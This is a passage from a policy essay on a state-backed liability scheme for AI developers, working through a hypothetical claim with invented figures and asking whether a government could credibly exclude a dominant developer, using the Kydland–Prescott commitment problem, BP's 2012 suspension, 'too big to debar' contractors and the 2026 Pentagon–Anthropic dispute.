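The table follows one claim from the missed audit to the last repayment. It assumes that thieves enter through a weakness the audit would have found, that the developer is strictly liable and that its business sells for $8bn. The agencies are hypothetical. The safety regulator has no responsibility for the state's money, and the claims body has no role in deciding whether the developer breached the conditions.

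| Step | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The safety regulator, when the developer misses the audit | The developer pays a $70m fine and has $8bn left |
| Certification | The claims body, within 30 days of the accident | The harm counts as one accident, with early estimates between $10bn and $25bn |
| First payment | The claims body | Victims with valid claims receive 80% of their losses |
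| Full payment | The claims body, with appeals to a court | Once the total is known to be $15bn, victims receive the rest |
| Finding of breach | A court, after the safety regulator investigates | The developer cannot show that the missed audit made no difference |
| Recourse | A receiver, under the court's supervision | The state recovers $8bn from the sale of the business |
| Levy | The finance ministry, using a formula set by law | Five other developers each pay $155m a year for ten years |
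| Continuing cover | The safety regulator | Earlier models keep their cover, and the new owner must pass an audit before releasing others |

The first payment is 80% because the state's $20bn limit would cover that share of the highest estimate, $25bn. The claims body does not wait for the finding of breach, which could take years.

The fine comes before the accident, so it does not compete with the state's later claim on the developer's assets. It also makes up for the incentive lost by limiting recourse to breaches that contributed to the accident.

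Of the $15bn, the primary insurer pays $1bn, the careless developer $8bn and the other developers $6bn, plus interest. The state recovers everything if those five companies survive and keep paying. If the court had found that the audit would have made no difference, none of the developers would have owed anything, and the state would have borne $14bn, which is the risk its premiums are supposed to cover.

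If the business sold for only $3bn, the other developers would have to repay $11bn, which would cost each of them about $285m a year for ten years. If the law limited each developer's annual payment to $155m, repayment would take just over 25 years, and the state would carry the debt in the meantime.

If the receiver found no buyer able to pass the audit, the safety regulator would have to order the receiver to shut down every model it still controlled. The state would continue to cover harm from any copies outside the receiver's control.

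## Whether a state could exclude a dominant developer

The threat of exclusion deters a developer only if it expects the state to carry it out. A developer is least likely to expect this if it is dominant, meaning that its customers, perhaps including the government, cannot quickly replace it. Excluding such a developer could hurt those customers badly.

### Three ways to withdraw cover

A state can withdraw its support by refusing to pay for a past accident. In the running example, this leaves the victims $6bn short. A pay-first rule prevents that shortfall.

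The state can instead end the developer's cover for future accidents and let it keep operating. Whoever is harmed next then bears the shortfall. The developer also becomes less careful, because without cover an accident costs it $8bn whether or not it complies. The audit therefore saves it only $80m a year instead of $160m. That is less than the audit's $100m price, so the developer will skip it unless it hopes to regain its cover.

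If a developer is not allowed to operate without cover, the state can avoid both problems by ending that cover. This closes the business, or at least stops new releases if earlier models keep their cover. It protects future victims best, but a government would find it the hardest step to take against a company it relies on.

### Why the threat may be empty

Economists call this a commitment problem. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built there, and the government announces that it will never pay for flood defences. People know that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government pays for the defences.

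A simplified version of their model shows what goes wrong. Let *x* be the care a developer takes, π the severity of the state's later response and *S*(*x*, π) the welfare of society. The developer chooses *x* according to the response it expects, so *x* depends on π. The best policy satisfies

∂*S*/∂π + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/dπ) = 0.

The second term is the deterrent effect. By the time an official responds to a breach, the developer has already chosen *x*, so the official ignores that term and picks the π that makes ∂*S*/∂π zero. Developers foresee this and take less care. This can happen even if the official is far-sighted and well informed. Kydland and Prescott attributed the problem to the lack of any mechanism to make later policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affected what people did earlier.

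Hospitals and government departments may each choose the best model available. But when many of them build their services around one developer's models, together they make it more expensive for the state to exclude that developer and make its threat to do so less believable.

The economist James Buchanan described a related problem, the Samaritan's dilemma, in a 1975 essay. A Samaritan gives money to someone in need, who then has less reason to improve their own situation. According to ProMarket, the essay was partly about "strategic courage", which here would mean refusing help now, despite the pain, so that people behave differently later. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* points out that Buchanan did not assume the Samaritan acts out of kindness. A government could therefore face the same dilemma with a developer it dislikes, because it needs the developer's models.

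### What exclusion costs

Suppose a developer has ignored every lesser sanction, and the state must decide whether to block its new models for a year. Customers can keep using the old models, but they lose money each month until they move to a rival. The loss is $50m a month for two months if the developer is minor, and $500m a month for 12 months if it is dominant. All the new figures here are invented.

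Blocking the new models prevents $150m of expected harm, as in the earlier timetable of sanctions, and shows the five other developers that the state will carry out its threat. Suppose all five would skip their audits for the next ten years if the state backed down. Each developer's audits are worth $50m a year to society after their cost, so keeping all five doing them is worth $2.5bn, ignoring interest.

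| | Minor developer | Dominant developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to customers | $0.1bn | $6bn |
| Harm prevented by blocking new models | $0.15bn | $0.15bn |
| Value of keeping the others careful | $2.5bn | $2.5bn |
| Net effect of exclusion | $2.55bn gain | $3.35bn loss |

Even apart from any deterrent effect, the state should exclude the minor developer if it breaks the rules. Once the dominant developer has broken them, the state does better not to exclude it. But if the dominant developer had believed it would be excluded, it would have bought the audit and its customers would have lost nothing.

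Even a small chance of exclusion can be enough to make the developer comply. If a year's exclusion would cost it $4bn in profit, it will buy the $100m audit as long as it thinks the chance of exclusion is above 2.5%. But the developer can make the same calculation as the state and may conclude that the chance is close to zero.

Dominance may also reduce the deterrent value of exclusion. A small developer knows that the state can easily do without it, so seeing a dominant developer go unpunished gives it little reason to expect the same leniency. If only one of the other five developers is large enough to hope for that leniency, excluding the dominant developer is worth $0.5bn in deterrence instead of $2.5bn. Exclusion would then be worthwhile only if customers switched in less than six weeks, compared with just over five months in the original example.

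These sums assume that no other penalty would keep the other developers careful. If fines and recourse already do so, exclusion adds less deterrence. The state can collect fines from a wealthy dominant developer without interrupting anyone's service. It needs exclusion mainly for a developer that would rather pay the fines than fix the danger, or that cannot pay them.

### BP and the Pentagon

The American government once excluded a very large supplier. On 28 November 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the oil company BP from new federal contracts. EPA's *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government* (2012) cited a "lack of business integrity" in BP's conduct over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. The suspension did not affect existing contracts.

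BP had been the military's main fuel supplier for years, according to the Center for Public Integrity, so the Pentagon stood to bear much of the cost of excluding it. But the Pentagon let large contracts expire instead of extending them. In *BP Is Biggest Loser Among U.S. Government Contractors*, Salant and Miller (2014) found that BP's net federal awards fell from $2.51bn in one year to minus $654m in the next, because agencies withdrew $685m of planned orders and placed only $31m of new ones. Other fuel companies took over, and three of them each sold the military more than $900m of fuel that year.

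The government made exceptions where it had no other supplier. Nine days after the suspension, the Pentagon's supply agency, the Defense Logistics Agency, allowed purchases from BP at airports where no other company sold fuel. The following year, officials wanted to sign a new three-year contract with BP at a Romanian airport used for military flights. The agency's *Compelling Reasons Determination Request* explains that BP was the only company supplying aircraft there. Buying without a contract would have cost 25 cents more per gallon, or about $1.2m over three years, and would not have guaranteed the supply. The agency approved the exemption.

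These exceptions fit the numerical example, since the government kept buying from BP only where it could not switch suppliers. Most of BP's fuel was easy to replace, and the exemptions were too narrow to undermine the suspension. An exemption for an AI model used throughout the government would weaken the sanction much more.

To end the ban, BP dropped its lawsuit against the suspension and accepted five years of ethics and safety requirements, checked by an independent auditor. Under EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014), BP's parent company also guaranteed that its subsidiaries would comply. The ban ended after 16 months, shortly before the government offered more than 40 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico for oil and gas exploration, according to PBS. The timing might suggest that officials also wanted BP to bid.

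The BP case is therefore good evidence that a government can exclude a major supplier, but weaker evidence that it could shut one down. BP could still sell fuel to everyone else, whereas an AI developer that lost compulsory cover would have to stop releasing models to all its customers at once.

### Too big to debar

Other large contractors have fared better than BP. A company that the American government "debars" cannot win new federal contracts for a set period. *FCPA Sanctions* (Stevenson and Wagoner, 2011) argues that some contractors are too big to debar. Between 1990 and 2002, many of the 43 largest contractors repeatedly broke the law or engaged in misconduct, but the government suspended or debarred only one of them, for five days. The government did exclude smaller companies. In 1987 alone, the Pentagon suspended or debarred contractors 898 times.

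Their main example is BAE Systems, a British defence company that paid about $400m in fines in March 2010 over corrupt payments abroad. Within a year it had won more than $6bn of American government contracts. A fine of that size may look like an ordinary business expense. However, the contracts' value overstates BAE's gain, since most of the money would have gone on doing the work.

Other companies have also avoided debarment. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, examined 427 foreign bribery cases and found that only two had led to debarment, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* The size of some companies cannot fully explain such a low rate. Governments may also have thought that fines were enough, or that companies had dismissed the people responsible.

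When American prosecutors charged BAE, European law automatically excluded companies convicted of corruption from public contracts. The prosecutors charged BAE with making false statements instead of bribery, which avoided triggering the ban. A senior Justice Department official told the Senate that he did not think the department ever wrote settlements to prevent debarment. But Stevenson and Wagoner point out that in the Siemens bribery case, the department told the court that it had considered the risk of debarment.

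In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required agencies to propose debarment within 30 days of a final judgment for foreign bribery, unless they waived the requirement, but the Senate never voted on it. The law firm Sheppard Mullin objects to such a rule in *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?*, arguing that debarment should protect the government from unreliable suppliers in the future, not add to the punishment for a past crime. An AI backstop could meet this objection by ending the exclusion once the developer had shown that it complied.

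### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The closest test for AI came in 2026, when the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute did not concern insurance or a failure to meet a safety duty.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also named the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

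Replacing Claude took the Pentagon just over seven months. It had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was built into several systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. In early October, Prensa Libre carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

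Officials described the switch as a success. Michael said that users of Maven, a military intelligence system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither man was neutral, because Michael helped make the decision and Palantir works for the Pentagon.

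Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official attributed this more to the limits of the government's AI platform, such as its lack of agents, than to the choice of model. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the switch reduced productivity.

Even so, the case is evidence that a government can sometimes do without a leading AI developer. The government had several capable alternatives, and officials were willing to accept months of disruption. But in the numerical example, a seven-month switch would cost $3.5bn, more than the $2.65bn that exclusion would gain. The Pentagon is also only one customer, and it has the staff and bargaining power to get help from rival developers. Ending a developer's compulsory cover would make thousands of hospitals, banks and small businesses look for alternatives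 at the same time.

The legal result was mixed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process before acting. The judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate designation made under another law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

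The same appeals court had already refused in April to suspend that designation. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. A state insurance scheme could not count on as much deference, since most of its decisions would not involve war.

The government also seemed unsure whether it wanted to stop working with Anthropic. Days before the ban, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had suggested using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. After the ban, officials continued to negotiate with Anthropic, and they later discussed working with it on its Mythos model. The California judge thought this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. If a state excluded a developer from the backstop while its departments kept asking for exemptions, the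 developer could likewise argue in court that those requests were inconsistent with the state's reasons for excluding it.

### Making the threat believable

A government can make exclusion cheaper by preparing substitutes before it needs them. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, whatever its dispute with Anthropic, and Stevenson and Wagoner recommend the same remedy for defence contractors. If preparation let the dominant developer's customers switch in three months instead of 12, exclusion would cost them $1.5bn instead of $6bn, and the state would gain by carrying it out. The state could, for example, bar hospitals and power companies from depending on a single developer. This would be like forbidding houses on the flood plain instead of promising not to build dams to protect them.

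The objection to keeping substitutes ready is the expense, because customers would have to maintain a second system and keep testing it, since the leading models change so often. In the example, audits of six developers are worth a net $300m a year to society. If substitutes cost more than that, deterrence alone does not justify them, although a spare system would also help when the main one fails, unless both have the same flaw.

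A narrower sanction, excluding only the model involved in the breach, could deter better because the developer would be more likely to believe the threat. Suppose that one model accounts for a quarter of the $6bn disruption and a quarter of the developer's $4bn loss. Blocking it would then cause $1.5bn of disruption and cost the developer $1bn. If the developer sees a 1% chance that the state will block all its new models, its expected loss is $40m and it will skip the audit. If it sees a 50% chance that the state will block the one model, its expected loss is $500m and it will comply.

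If a state excluded only one model, the developer might release nearly the same model under another name. Excluding one model also makes little sense if the breach affects the whole company, as poor security usually does. BP had received similarly narrow sanctions before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. After an oil spill in Alaska and an explosion at a Texas refinery, the EPA sent BP subsidiaries disqualification notices in 2008 and 2009, each naming a single facility. A different subsidiary ran the Deepwater Horizon well, which may be why sanctions on individual facilities had not made it more careful.

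Automatic triggers would remove the discretion that causes the commitment problem. The law could end a developer's cover after 360 days without an audit, whatever officials then preferred. The BAE case suggests that officials might still evade such a rule. A bribery conviction would have automatically led to a European ban, so prosecutors chose another charge. An auditor under pressure could similarly pass a dominant developer "with reservations", so the law would need to define a pass precisely.

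Automatic exclusion might also discourage developers from reporting their own breaches. The Justice Department argued that mandatory debarment would give companies less reason to report their own bribery. Stevenson and Wagoner instead expect the threat of debarment to lead more companies to confess in the hope of leniency. Both could be right because, as with recourse, the result depends on whether confessing reduces the penalty. A developer that reports its own breach and corrects it by a fixed date should therefore not be automatically excluded.

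The state could also let an independent body decide whether to exclude a developer. The agency that suspended BP did not depend on BP's fuel. The Pentagon, which had BP as its main supplier, might never have suspended the company. A body responsible only for enforcing the conditions would give more weight to deterrence than a minister whose department used the models. Independence would also protect developers from political punishment of the kind the California judge found in Anthropic's case.

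Such a body might pay too little attention to how exclusion harms customers. The legislature could also overrule it when a popular service was about to close. A compromise would let ministers use the 90-day postponement suggested earlier only once, and only if they published the expected cost and a plan for replacing the developer. Carrying out the plan during the delay would lower that cost, though a minister might publish a plan and not act on it.

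Temporary public administration could punish a developer's owners while keeping its customers supplied. An official would take control of the developer, keep its existing models running and make it pass its audits, then return it to its owners or sell it. Customers would barely notice, so the state would have less reason to back down from punishing the owners.

Putting a developer under a state-appointed administrator differs from resolving a failed bank because the developer may be solvent. Its owners would have a strong claim to compensation if the state took more than it needed to make the company safe. Few public officials know how to run an AI company. The government might also use the company for its own purposes. Hegseth suggested using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. An administrator appointed for safety reasons could remove such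 restrictions with a single order.

The law should therefore require a court to approve the appointment and limit its length. It should also bar the administrator from releasing new models or weakening existing safeguards. Without new releases, the developer would still lose most of what it would have lost through exclusion, but its customers would have time to decide whether to leave.
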